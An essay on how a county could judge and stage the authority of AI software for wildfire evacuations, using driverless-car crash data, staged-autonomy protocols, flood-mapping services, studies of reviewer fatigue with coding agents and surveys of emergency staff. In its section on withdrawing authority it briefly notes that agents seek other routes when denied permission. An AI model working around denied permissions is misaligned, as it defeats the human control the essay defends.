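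The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away while children were boarding and leaving buses, and said Waymo refused. When asked about the federal investigation, the company pointed to its overall safety record. But if a car meets a stopped bus once in 10,000 miles and wrongly passes one in 100, it makes the mistake only once in a million miles. The district needed to know the failure rate per stopped bus. The county likewise needs to know the failure rate for each fire.

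Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars that December to change their software, without taking them off the road. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was fully installed, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

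Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* recounts an earlier federal investigation that covered 22 reports of collisions and unexpected behaviour and ended after software updates. That outcome shows that the company responded to the known cases, but the school-bus incidents show why someone should keep counting incidents after an investigation closes.

### What remote staff do

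When a Waymo car encounters something it can't interpret, it can request more information from a person in a remote centre. The software keeps driving and uses the answer to decide what to do. Most of the car's manoeuvres happen without human review, but when the car requests information first, the arrangement is closer to selective autonomy.

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" to an agent in Michigan. The agent wrongly answered no, which led the car to drive past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) bases this account on the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings. The investigators also found that six vehicles in all passed the same bus, so this kind of mistake isn't limited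 to software.

Remote staff also help after an incident. In Santa Monica, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo says an independent audit found that its remote assistance follows good industry practice.

Waymo's crash rates combine miles driven with and without such help, so they measure the safety of the software and the remote staff together. They can't show how safe the cars would be without the staff, so a buyer who removed the remote centre could not rely on them.

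### When the whole fleet makes the same mistake

*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three driverless Waymo cars drove into the same closed construction zone on a California freeway on 5 November 2026. Their errors probably had a common cause, because the cars ran similar software and met the same cones and signs. Errors in evacuation orders based on one faulty road map would also have a common cause.

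Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. It withdrew its cars from freeways in May, recalled about 3,800 of them in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). After the November incidents, California banned the cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them. The company said nobody was hurt in the construction zones.

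These failures are consistent with the good injury figures. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too few freeway miles, so it didn't measure safety on freeways, where the construction-zone problem arose.

A shared weakness can also stop a whole fleet at once. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) lists robotaxis shutting down during a San Francisco power cut among Waymo's earlier problems. If a similar event stopped 1,000 cars for one hour a year, each car would be out of action for about 0.01 per cent of the year. That looks trivial as an average, but during that hour 1,000 cars may be standing in the streets while fire engines try to get through.

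When a driverless car can't resolve a situation on its own, stopping and requesting help from a human agent is often sensible. But if 1,000 cars request help at once and 50 agents each take 30 seconds per request, the last car waits ten minutes. A company that hires enough agents for an ordinary day will have too few on the day when the cars most need them.

Infobae reports that Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that combined safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and traffic jams. The objection is fair, though it doesn't make the injury figures wrong. A city needs both the rate of harm per mile and a separate limit on how many cars may fail at the same time.

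### Tesla, Zoox and Cruise

No other US company has a comparable public record. In January 2026, Tesla began offering rides in Austin without a safety monitor in the car, according to Republic World's *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China* (2026). In September it launched a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. *NHTSA, Tesla'nın Cybercab'leri için soruşturma başlattı* reports that Texas then had 420 registered Tesla autonomous vehicles, 45 of them Cybercabs.

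NHTSA opened an audit of the Cybercab on the day the car launched. The agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the audit will examine how Tesla decided that the car met federal standards, including whether it treated some of them as inapplicable. The audit mainly concerns the car's missing controls and won't show how well the software drives.

Tesla told Congress that cars using its supervised driving software travel 5.1 million miles between major collisions, compared with a US average of 699,000. Those cars have a driver who is supposed to watch the road and take over when needed. The figure therefore reflects the driver and the software together, and can't be used as evidence for a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

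Amazon's Zoox received federal permission in the summer of 2026 to charge for rides in Las Vegas in cars built without driver's controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026). The insurance institute counted 10 crashes involving Zoox vehicles that a person would probably have reported to the police, and 50 involving vehicles from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. Neither company published its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates from these counts.

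One of Cruise's driverless cars dragged a woman several metres, and General Motors later gave up the business. After such a crash, a regulator has to judge how the car behaved and, separately, how fully the company reported the crash. Engineers may be able to correct the software, but a company that conceals part of what happened makes the federal crash record less reliable, because that record depends on what companies disclose.

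### What carries over to evacuations and ambulances

Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week and have about 3 injury crashes, where human drivers would have about 15 over the same distance. If a software update doubled Waymo's rate, the change would probably show up within a month. The county has one dangerous fire every five years, so a bad update to its evacuation software could go unnoticed for decades.

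Driving also gives clearer feedback than wildfire evacuation does. A car's sensors record within seconds whether it has hit something, and the same kinds of junction come up thousands of times a day. Two fires may differ in wind, roads and the number of people at home. If the county evacuates Zone 7 and the fire turns away, officials still have to work out whether the order was reasonable.

A county can apply the methods used to evaluate driverless cars to its own software more readily than it can apply the results. It can demand a count of how often the software faced each kind of decision and how often it failed. It can also record dangerous orders that happened to hurt nobody, and test what the software does when a power cut affects every zone at once. It can do all of this without waiting for hundreds of fires. But the county can't use Waymo's 82 per cent reduction in injuries to estimate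 how often its own software would send people over a closed bridge.

Sending ambulances is closer to driving because it produces many cases, about 18,000 a year for a service that handles 50 calls a day. If the software chose the wrong ambulance once in 100 calls and an update doubled that rate, the service could probably detect the change in two or three weeks, provided that someone checked afterwards which ambulance should have gone.

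## How organisations extend an AI system's authority in stages

A county has too few dangerous fires to judge its software by counting mistakes. It can, however, start the software on work where mistakes do little harm and give it more authority as evidence builds up that it is reliable. Angelidis and colleagues have written a detailed plan of this kind for AI agents that map disasters. An agent starts by fetching data, moves up one role each time it passes a test, and moves back down if it later fails.

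### Five roles and five stages

One proposed scheme for extending an agent's authority uses the five user roles from Feng and colleagues' scale and adds the evidence required for each. When the user is an operator, the agent finds satellite images and answers simple questions, and it must report when no suitable image exists. When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a flood map for the analyst to edit and shows where the map is uncertain. When the user is a consultant, the agent runs a longer workflow with checkpoints, but only after it has repeatedly given correct answers on archived emergencies. When the user is an approver, the agent prepares a finished product for sign-off, which requires agreement with analysts on live events and evidence that others can reproduce. When the user is an observer, the agent acts without approval.

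An agent qualifies for these roles by going through five stages.

| Stage | Setting | What testers measure | What allows promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Prepared tasks, some unanswerable | Accuracy, pass^k, abstention, calibration, cost per correct answer | Stable pass^k, and abstention above the operator's threshold |
| Replay | Archived emergencies | Agreement with the maps delivered at the time, reproducible evidence, time taken | Results within the service's usual tolerance |
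| Shadow operation | Live events, nothing released | Agreement with analysts, useful abstentions, analyst time saved | Good results across types of event |
| Supervised use | Outputs pass through normal quality control | Share rejected, effort needed to correct them | Few rejections over a set period |
| Conditional autonomy | Low-consequence tasks only | Continuous monitoring | No further stage; any drift revokes the authority |

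At the benchmark stage, the county would write tasks about its own roads and run each one five times. Some tasks would have no good answer, such as a request to mark the open roads in Zone 9 from an image full of smoke. According to Angelidis and colleagues, no agent has formally passed this stage, because no benchmark reports both pass^k and abstention. GeoNatureAgent comes close, because its makers could probably calculate both from their existing results.

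In replay, the software receives the data from a past fire in the order they arrived. If the archive holds a road map that someone corrected the next morning, the software gets information that the officers never had, and the test is too easy. Evaluators can compare a mapping agent's output with the map that analysts delivered, but they can only compare an evacuation planner's output with the order that officers gave, which may have been late. If the software would have cleared Zone 9 twenty minutes sooner, that difference lowers its score on a simple measure of agreement. Experts therefore need to judge the disagreements, preferably without knowing which plan came from the software.

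Shadow operation exposes the software to live problems such as a weather station that stops reporting. The duty officer must make her own plan before she sees the software's, or she may copy it and raise the agreement score. If a hundred counties each had one dangerous fire every five years, together they would have about 20 a year. Twenty fires without a failure would show only that the failure rate was below about 14 per cent. Smaller fires would add cases, but they are easier.

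Under supervised use, the officer sees the plans on her screen and approves, edits or rejects them. Angelidis and colleagues reserve the last stage for tasks whose errors do little harm and are quickly detected, such as screening out cloudy images. Under their protocol, the planner may never order an evacuation alone, however well it performs. The fallback order for Zone 7 in the section on flood barriers would need a separate safety case.

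Even cloud screening may cause harm. If the filter discards the only clear image of Zone 9, the planner works from an old one and nobody sees what the planner missed. The county would have to grade each task by the later decisions that depend on it.

The protocol lets the operator set every threshold. Emergency services differ in what they can tolerate, but a county that wants to save money could set lenient thresholds and still claim to have followed the protocol. The county should at least derive its thresholds from its tolerable-risk target and publish them before the tests begin.

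### Whether the proposal is too cautious

Angelidis and colleagues judge that current evidence supports only the operator and collaborator roles. Agents often choose the right tools but become unreliable after a few steps, and nobody has published a replay or shadow study of an agent that works with satellite data.

I think the staged protocol will still be useful as AI systems become more accurate, because an agent that really has become dependable should pass the early stages quickly. Accuracy does seem to be improving. *GeoFaham* reports a score of 0.940 on its makers' own 40 disaster tasks, compared with 0.879 for Codex, a general coding agent. Angelidis and colleagues use GeoBenchX, where the most accurate model was the worst at refusing, to argue that trust won't necessarily follow. I find this a weaker argument for the protocol, because the result comes from one generation of models,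 and calibration, at least, has improved in newer ones.

Angelidis and colleagues point out that having a person check the output is not enough, because people can check only what they see. Without evidence and stated uncertainty, they end up approving it without scrutiny. But a busy officer may not read the extra evidence she is given. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to let AI assistants do, concludes that more transparency does not always make oversight easier.

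They also answer the complaint that abstention makes agents less useful by saying that each service can choose its own balance between coverage and risk. That works only if a person has time to take over the cases the agent declines.

The supervised stage needs a limit on how many outputs agents produce, as well as on rejections. Operational services already have quality control, and Angelidis and colleagues want agents' outputs to go through it. But if a team that can check ten maps a day receives a hundred, it will either delay them or check them less carefully.

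### What Copernicus lets a machine publish

Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme, runs two flood-mapping services with very different amounts of automation. In one, Rapid Mapping, people start the work, make the map and check it. UN-SPIDER's *Copernicus Emergency Management Service (EMS)* explains that only authorised users can request a map directly, and that local authorities and charities must go through them. Experts then collect and process the images, which takes hours or days. Both the provider and an independent body check the map's quality. *The Copernicus EMS Validation service*, by Donezar Hoyos, Albizua Huarte and Amezketa Lizarraga, describes a separate validation service alongside the mapping teams.

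The Global Flood Monitoring service, launched in 2021, publishes maps without human involvement except for system maintenance. Wagner, Bauer-Marschallinger and colleagues (2026), in *The fully-automatic Sentinel-1 Global Flood Monitoring service*, report that it typically delivers a map within five hours after the satellite takes the image. The service uses radar, which works through cloud. Smooth water reflects the signal away from the satellite, so a flooded field looks dark. Wind can roughen the water and make it look like land, and sand and airport runways can look like water.

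The service combines three flood-mapping algorithms with maps of permanent and seasonal water. It also publishes a layer showing how likely flooding is and marks areas where radar can't detect it reliably. *GFM Product Output Layers*, part of EODC's technical documentation, says that identifying these areas is essential to any automated global flood monitoring system. Marking them is already a form of abstention, worked out in advance from the physics of radar.

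The satellite flood map's worst weakness is the time between images. According to Wagner and colleagues, a significant percentage of floods may go undetected because no satellite passes over them in time. With two satellites working, most of Europe gets an image every one to three days, and much of the world gets one every six to twelve days. A flood that lasts twelve hours in a place imaged every three days has a one in six chance of appearing in any image. The map is useful for seeing how far a large flood has spread, but a county couldn't rely on it to decide when to evacuate people.

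The service also went through something like the protocol's early stages. A feasibility study concluded that the methods were ready for operational use. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) then assessed the product in two phases, first the flood outlines and later also the map of normal water and the plausibility of the excluded areas. People still check the service, but not each map. The Copernicus Emergency Management Service's *Global Flood Monitoring Annual Product and Service Quality Assessment Report 2023* (2024) describes automated checks, planned offline checks and performance indicators that staff review every quarter. GeoVille's *Global Flood Monitoring* (2023) describes a tool that its staff use to validate sample points by hand.

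This is the closest precedent for letting software publish high-stakes spatial information without human review. However, the software follows a fixed procedure rather than choosing its own steps, and it only produces a map. Europe's flood and forest-fire early-warning systems go a little further. They supply forecasts and hazard information to national and regional authorities, according to *Quality-assured meteorological data for the Copernicus Emergency Management Service*.

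| System | Output | Where people remain |
|---|---|---|
| Copernicus Rapid Mapping | A map | They request it, make it, check it and decide how to use it |
| Global Flood Monitoring | A map | They maintain the system, check samples and decide how to use the map |
| European flood and forest-fire systems | Forecasts and hazard information for authorities | The authorities decide how to respond |
| ShakeAlert | A public warning | Residents decide whether to take cover |
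| Maeslant barrier | A closed barrier | A team watches and can take over |

An alert can also trigger a modest response. JRC (2017) wrote a step-by-step procedure for booking satellites in advance when an alert predicts a disaster. A false alarm wastes some satellite time, so booking satellites would be a sensible early task for an agent. Connecting a siren to the same alert would require far stronger evidence, even if the software that produced the alert stayed the same.

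### What happens to approval as people gain experience

Software developers have given agents more authority than emergency services have, and their tools record what they approve. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes and runs code. When Anthropic collected the data for its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users had to approve each action by default but could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent.

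Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

The company acknowledges two other possible explanations, that experienced users may attempt harder tasks and that new users may not have changed the default yet. The users who stay also differ from those who leave. The data cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent would probably have stopped using it long before reaching that number. The curve therefore doesn't show how much any one person's trust grew.

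Interruptions are also an imperfect sign that people are supervising an agent closely. In Anthropic's sample, only 32 per cent of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

*SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted or pushed back on 50.2 per cent of prompts, mostly to correct the agent after it had finished. Users pushed back about equally often whether they shared the coding or left all of it to the agent, but the code contained about three times as many new security vulnerabilities per line when the agent did all the coding. Users can evidently object often and still miss dangerous mistakes.

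In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's record to 36.8 per cent in the second. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

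Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than well-founded trust, because reviewers who had learned to trust the agents would still inspect the code as deeply as before. But reviewers usually comment when they find a fault, so if the agents improved during 2025, careful reviewers would also have written less. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure code quality directly, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

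### Telling earned trust from fatigue

The county would face the same difficulty in supervised use. Suppose 10 per cent of its software's plans are wrong, and the officer catches 60 per cent of those and rejects 2 per cent of the good ones. A year later, her approval rate has risen by about four percentage points.

| | Software wrong | Officer catches | Plans approved | Wrong plans approved, per 100 |
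|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10% | 60% | 92% | 4.0 |
| Later, if the software improved | 4% | 60% | 96% | 1.6 |
| Later, if the officer tired | 10% | 25% | 96% | 7.5 |

The approval rate is the same in the last two rows, but nearly five times as many wrong plans get through when the officer is tired. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a practitioner's rule that lets an agent take a type of action alone once people approve about 95 per cent of its proposals unchanged. This rule would let the software act alone in both cases. The practitioner always requires human approval for irreversible actions, which would protect the county. Nobody has measured whether 95 per cent is the right figure.

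The protocol for crisis mapping has the same weakness, because it lets an agent move beyond supervised use when quality control rejects few of its outputs. Software can also have this weakness. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a prototype agent that uses a user's past approvals, rejections and edits to learn how often to ask for help. If the user approved actions because they were tired, the agent may learn to ask less often just when it needs more checking.

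Planted errors give the most direct evidence of how well people review an AI system's requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one request for permission contained an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in the session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Testers had learned nothing to suggest that such commands were safe, so fatigue or habit explains the drop much better than earned trust does.

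An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so keeping the testers as a second check would have raised the catch rate by only about half a percentage point.

Anthropic was promoting the automatic check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. A command that deletes a database is also easier for software to recognise than an evacuation plan that omits Zone 9. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

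How the system requests approval also seems to matter. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of requests for single actions but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but the contrast suggests that the county should show its officer one evacuation plan rather than twenty separate orders.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording approval times, edits and rejections, re-examining a sample of approved cases, and planting deliberately wrong proposals that the system blocks before they take effect. The county should time how long a plan is open on the officer's screen, not how long it waits for her. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because work was queuing rather than people reading more carefully.

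A software update is another test of whether an officer's trust rests on evidence or habit. An officer who relies on evidence should check more closely for a while after the supplier changes the model, rather than carry on approving as before.

### Keeping the ability to take authority back

A useful log lets someone else reconstruct the decision. It records which satellite images the software used, when they were taken, the road map version, each tool's output and who approved the result. Angelidis and colleagues propose re-running the evidence that an agent cites and counting how many of its claims come out the same. This would expose an invented population figure or the wrong file, but not an outdated road map.

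An independent auditor can compare the log with what was on the ground. The auditor should choose the cases and include days when the software recommended nothing, because the officer's approval record leaves out warnings the software failed to give.

Rollback restores an earlier version of the software or returns the work to people, but it can't undo every action already taken. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, but an evacuation order is irreversible. Developers seem to care about such limits. In 59 per cent of the responses about granting agents more autonomy in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), they wanted them to be bounded, observable or reversible.

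Returning the work to people also takes practice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge a handover and how long they take to gain competent control. An officer might answer an alarm in ten seconds but need five minutes to understand the fire.

The county also has to withdraw authority in a way the software can't work around. As *Let the Agent Do It?* points out, agents look for another route when someone denies them permission. Cutting the software's access to the siren controls is safer than instructing it not to use them.

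An organisation should write down the conditions for withdrawing authority before the software goes live. "Any drift" is too vague a condition. Suppose a cloud filter makes mistakes on 2 per cent of images and staff check 200 images a month. They would expect four mistakes, but would find five or more in 37 per cent of months by chance alone. If the county revoked authority only at ten or more mistakes, false alarms would occur in fewer than 1 per cent of months. However, it would then have only a little over a one-in-four chance of detecting a doubled error rate in the first month.

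Evacuations are too rare even for that, so the county might withdraw authority whenever the supplier changes the model, a road or weather feed is more than ten minutes old, or a single plan sends people over a bridge that a sensor reports closed. Claude Code has a simple rule of this kind, returning to asking the user after its automatic check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

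That rule works because a developer is usually close by. During a fire, the county's only officer may be on the radio when the software can't complete its task. If the road feed fails at 2:14 and the order is due at 2:44, the software should alert her immediately so that she has half an hour to make a plan.

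## Surveys of what the public and practitioners say they would accept

Software that passes every technical test still needs acceptance from the people it affects. Researchers usually measure acceptance by asking people, and the answers depend heavily on whom they ask and how they word the questions. Emergency staff mostly say that they welcome AI that transcribes, translates and gathers information, but that people should still make the decisions. Their answers are less clear about where a routine task ends and a decision begins.

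### What emergency staff would hand over

The newest survey covers 740 people who work in emergency communications, mainly in centres that answer 911 calls in the United States. In December 2026, 42 per cent of centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI (Carey, 2026, in *Survey*). Respondents wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcribing and translating calls and handling non-emergency ones. They broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers.

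That last answer is about jobs and doesn't show whether respondents would accept a system that acts alone on some calls. A centre could keep all its staff and still let software automatically send an ambulance when it detects a cardiac arrest.

Some of the routine tasks also contain high-stakes decisions. Before software can handle a non-emergency call, a person or a program has to decide that it isn't an emergency. If software makes that judgement for 600 calls and mistakes an emergency for a non-emergency in one of every 200, three people who need urgent help will be handled as if they could wait. Transcription carries a similar but smaller risk, because an ambulance may go to 15th Street when the caller said 50th.

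An earlier survey asked about automated triage, which sorts calls by urgency. NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025) describes the survey as a joint project of NENA, the professional association for 911 staff, and Carbyne, which sells software to 911 centres. The survey drew 1,379 responses, according to Police1. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* reports that 86 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with AI in call-taking. When asked what would most relieve their workload, 55 per cent chose translation, 49 per cent automated triage and 41 per cent transcription. Among those already using AI, only 10 per cent were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants.

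A tired call-taker may want help with triage without wanting software to make the final decision. Intrado (2026), another supplier, holds that a person must explicitly approve every dispatch, every closed incident and any other choice with real-world effects. But if staff work through a queue that software has sorted, the software still decides who gets help last, even when the centre follows this rule.

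### What emergency managers want

Emergency managers plan for disasters and coordinate the response, so their work is closer to the county's evacuation decisions. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports on consultations that the non-profit programme Aspen Digital held between October 2025 and spring 2026. According to StateScoop, managers in its workshops named 40 possible uses for AI, and demand was strongest for situational awareness, operational coordination and public information. Greenberg described AI as a tool to augment people rather than replace them.

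Those uses can give the AI very different amounts of authority. "Public information" could mean drafting a warning for an officer to edit, or sending one to 60,000 phones. "Coordination" could mean showing where the fire engines are, or directing them. Wanting help with coordination does not mean that a manager has agreed to either version.

Aspen Digital's *AI for Disasters and Emergencies* (2026) cites a RAND count of 1,179 AI-enabled products from 717 companies, across 45 areas of emergency management. Because the count covers what companies are trying to sell, it is weak evidence of what emergency managers trust.

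*To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* draws on workshops with American managers and describes AI that improves evacuation routes and hazard forecasts. Most managers remained cautious. They worried about bias and systems that don't show how they reach a decision, and they wanted AI to supplement human judgement when lives were at stake.

Some officials want people to keep making the decisions even when there is almost no time. At a panel in May 2026, the director of the national operations centre at the United Arab Emirates' emergency authority said that his teams often had 90 seconds to respond to missiles and drones. Khaleej Times' *'People make the call'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the process remained centred on people. In one case, operators had to delay an interception because there were civilians below. The director was willing to let AI handle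 routine power and communication failures.

That example shows why officials want to keep such decisions, but not that a person will usually decide better. Another panellist, a former head of British defence intelligence, argued that failures in a crisis come more often from flawed judgement than from missing information, and that pressure makes human biases stronger. Both men could be right, since a person may notice the civilians and still take too long to act.

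### Why surveys of AI use disagree

Three other surveys covered a wider range of public safety staff, including police and firefighters. PowerDMS's *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI* (2026) covers 1,975 people. Verizon's sixth annual survey (2026) had over 1,000 respondents, according to Police1's *Disaster continuity starts with a reliable network*. Mark43's *2026 Public Safety Trends Report* includes an online survey of American staff from October 2025.

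The figures for how many people or centres use AI range from 23 per cent to nearly half.

| Source | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PowerDMS | Public safety staff who use AI in daily work | 23% |
| Verizon | Daily use of AI on the job by public safety staff | Nearly 32% |
| Carey | 911 centres using, piloting or evaluating AI | 42% |
| Intrado | 911 professionals already using AI | Nearly half |

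The first two figures measure nearly the same thing but differ by about nine percentage points. If both came from random samples of the same workforce, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3.5 points. Use may have grown between the two surveys, or the surveys may have reached different kinds of staff.

Carey's figure groups centres that rely on AI every day with centres that have only begun to consider it. It also describes centres, although individuals answered the questions. If thirty people responded from a large city centre and one from a rural centre, counting each answer equally would give the city centre thirty times the weight.

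The 2025 Pulse survey and Carey both report 42 per cent, but the two figures measure opposite things. The Pulse figure is the share of centres that were *not* yet using AI but were interested in it, so the two can't be compared to measure change.

Verizon's surveys track change better because the same firm surveyed the same professions each year. Daily use was 12 per cent in 2025, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Verizon Study Reveals Tech Adoption by First Responders*, and rose to about 2.7 times that level a year later. The edition before that 2025 survey reported 14 per cent, but that was the share of agencies using "AI or smart solutions" at all, so the apparent dip in 2025 probably comes from the difference in wording.

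Expectations of daily AI use also rose, from 46 per cent in 2025 who expected it within five years to 56 per cent in 2026 who expected it within three. Anyone who expects daily use within three years also expects it within five, so the five-year figure for 2026 is at least 56 per cent.

### Support for AI and support for oversight

Mark43, which sells software to police forces, reports that 93 per cent of American first responders would support their agency's use of AI to improve operations. The question is leading, because few people would oppose improving operations. Among the police in the survey, 79 per cent called human oversight essential. The other 21 per cent may think oversight is useful but not essential, or have no opinion, so they can't be counted as supporters of software that acts alone.

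The survey also found that 93 per cent of police trusted their colleagues and leaders to use AI responsibly. This figure measures trust in people rather than in AI systems. An officer with no faith in a system could give the same answer because she trusts her chief not to use it.

People can also call oversight essential without having the staff, rules and practice needed to provide it. Half the agencies in PowerDMS's survey had no AI policy, and 66 per cent had given staff no formal training. The two surveys asked different people, but together they make it likely that many agencies expect human oversight without having told anyone how to do it. People who believe in oversight may also do it badly. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, 86 per cent of paid testers let through a dangerous command that they had the power to refuse.

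Most of these surveys come from companies that sell technology to the people they surveyed. The numbers may still be accurate, but this interest influences which questions the companies ask and which answers they publicize. People who find AI interesting are also more likely to fill in a survey about it, and a large sample doesn't correct for this. Deloitte (2025) approached a known group of 55 state and territory emergency agencies and received 42 responses, so readers can at least judge how much of the group might be missing.

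Interviews have a similar problem. The US telecommunications agency NTIA spoke to 14 leaders of 911 centres and visited four sites to help other directors see how centres use AI effectively. Such a study can show how successful projects worked, but it would be a poor way to estimate how many failed.

### How many times safer than a person?

The public has had less say in these discussions. Ramos, in *Governing AI in emergency communications*, describes panels of police and community members that discussed AI in dispatch in May 2025. Participants doubted that people would trust a computerised voice in a crisis and worried that the software would misinterpret critical information. Many still concluded that the advantages outweighed the risks if agencies introduced AI carefully.

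Researchers can measure such conditional support more precisely by asking survey respondents for a number, such as how many times safer than a human driver a driverless car must be before they would accept it. The answer is hard to interpret unless the question specifies which human driver and which kind of harm.

Waymo's cars had 183 injury crashes where average drivers would have had 1,024, which makes them about 5.6 times as safe by that measure. That would satisfy someone who demanded that they be five times as safe as average drivers, but not someone who demanded ten times. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the factor is about 19, which would satisfy both.

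Many people also think they drive better than average. Someone who believes her crash rate is half the average will see the same cars as only 2.8 times as safe as she is. If she wants a car five times as safe as she is, it has to be ten times as safe as the average driver.

A driver who believes she is safer than average may well be right. Suppose nine drivers have one crash each over some period and a tenth has eleven. The average is two, so nine of the ten are better than average. Drunk and reckless drivers raise the average on real roads in the same way, so a careful driver is right to ask that a self-driving car be safer than the average driver.

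A driver can't learn much about her own risk from a clean record. At the human crash rate in Waymo's comparison, an average driver who covers 10,000 miles a year has about a 69 per cent chance of going ten years without an injury crash. A driver twice as dangerous has a 47 per cent chance. Either may take a clean record as proof of skill, even though she probably knows plenty of people with the same record. A driver who thinks she is twice as safe as average, but is really average, may turn down a car that would cut her risk by four-fifths.

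The way a survey describes risk can also change people's answers. When Ladkin wrote about Germany's roads, the country had about 5,000 road deaths a year, or roughly one for every 16,000 people. If cars five times as safe replaced every vehicle, a survey could accurately describe the result as a fall in each person's yearly risk to about one in 80,000, or as machines killing 1,000 people a year. The second description leaves out the 4,000 deaths avoided each year and draws attention to deaths for which a company might be to blame.

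People have good reasons to demand a safety margin. The published safety figure may be wrong, a fleet can make the same mistake in many places at once, and a passenger can't reduce her risk by paying closer attention. If the true crash rate might be double the estimate, requiring cars to be twice as safe as human drivers by that estimate protects against ending up with more crashes.

Requiring a larger safety margin means more deaths during the wait for better cars, which a survey question can easily hide. If self-driving cars twice as safe as human drivers were available now and could replace every vehicle at once, waiting ten years for better ones would lead to about 25,000 additional deaths in Germany. The actual number would be lower because people replace their cars gradually. Even so, people who ask for cars ten times as safe as human drivers should know that they are also choosing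 a longer wait.

For an evacuation system, an absolute limit on failures is more useful than a multiple of human reliability, because two residents could both ask for "five times better than a person" and mean standards that differ tenfold. In the Health and Safety Executive's planning figures, a typical operator fails one time in ten. Software five times as reliable would fail in one fire in 50, which is four times the county's limit of one in 200. If the baseline were an exceptional operator who fails one time in 100, software five times as reliable would fail in one fire in 500.

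### What riders can and can't tell us

Driverless taxis drive millions of miles a week, so many people evidently accept them in practice. If surveyed passengers say they trust the cars, that doesn't show that riding created the trust, because people who already trust the cars will choose to ride first.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 400 trust driverless cars. Of those 400, 170 take a ride, as do 30 of the 600 who don't trust the cars, and six of those 30 come to trust them as a result. Afterwards, 88 per cent of riders trust the cars, compared with 29 per cent of everyone else. The gap is 59 percentage points, although riding changed only six people's minds. To measure the effect of a ride, researchers would have to ask the same people before and after, and preferably offer rides at random.

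Living with a driverless taxi service may make residents more or less accepting of it. They may see the taxis drive past without incident for a year, or get stuck behind a row of them during a power cut. Surveys of passengers would leave out residents who don't ride in the taxis.

People may also obey a system that they say they distrust. In Robinette's staged emergency, all 13 people who had just watched the robot perform poorly as a guide still followed it. A resident who tells a pollster that she wouldn't trust an automatic evacuation order may still leave when she receives one and smells smoke. Another may support the system in principle but refuse to leave without her dog.

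The county therefore can't assume that everyone who leaves trusts the automatic order. If 80 per cent of Zone 7 leaves after one, some residents will have trusted it, while others will have seen the flames or followed their neighbours. Asking people soon afterwards why they left would help to separate these motives, particularly if the county had recorded their views before the fire.

### Asking people who can't opt out

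A taxi company can operate in a city where 30 per cent of people refuse to use it, because each passenger agrees to each trip and those who object can take a bus, although they still share the streets with the taxis. An evacuation system has to work for a whole zone, and its orders affect even the residents who ignore them, because their roads fill with neighbours who obey.

Majority support can also conceal strong opposition where the risk is greatest. Each of the county's 20 zones has about 3,000 people. If every resident of Zones 7 and 9 rejected the system, a county poll could still show 90 per cent support. A random sample of 740 residents would include only about 37 from Zone 9, too few to estimate opinion there to within 15 percentage points. The county would need to survey the most exposed zones separately.

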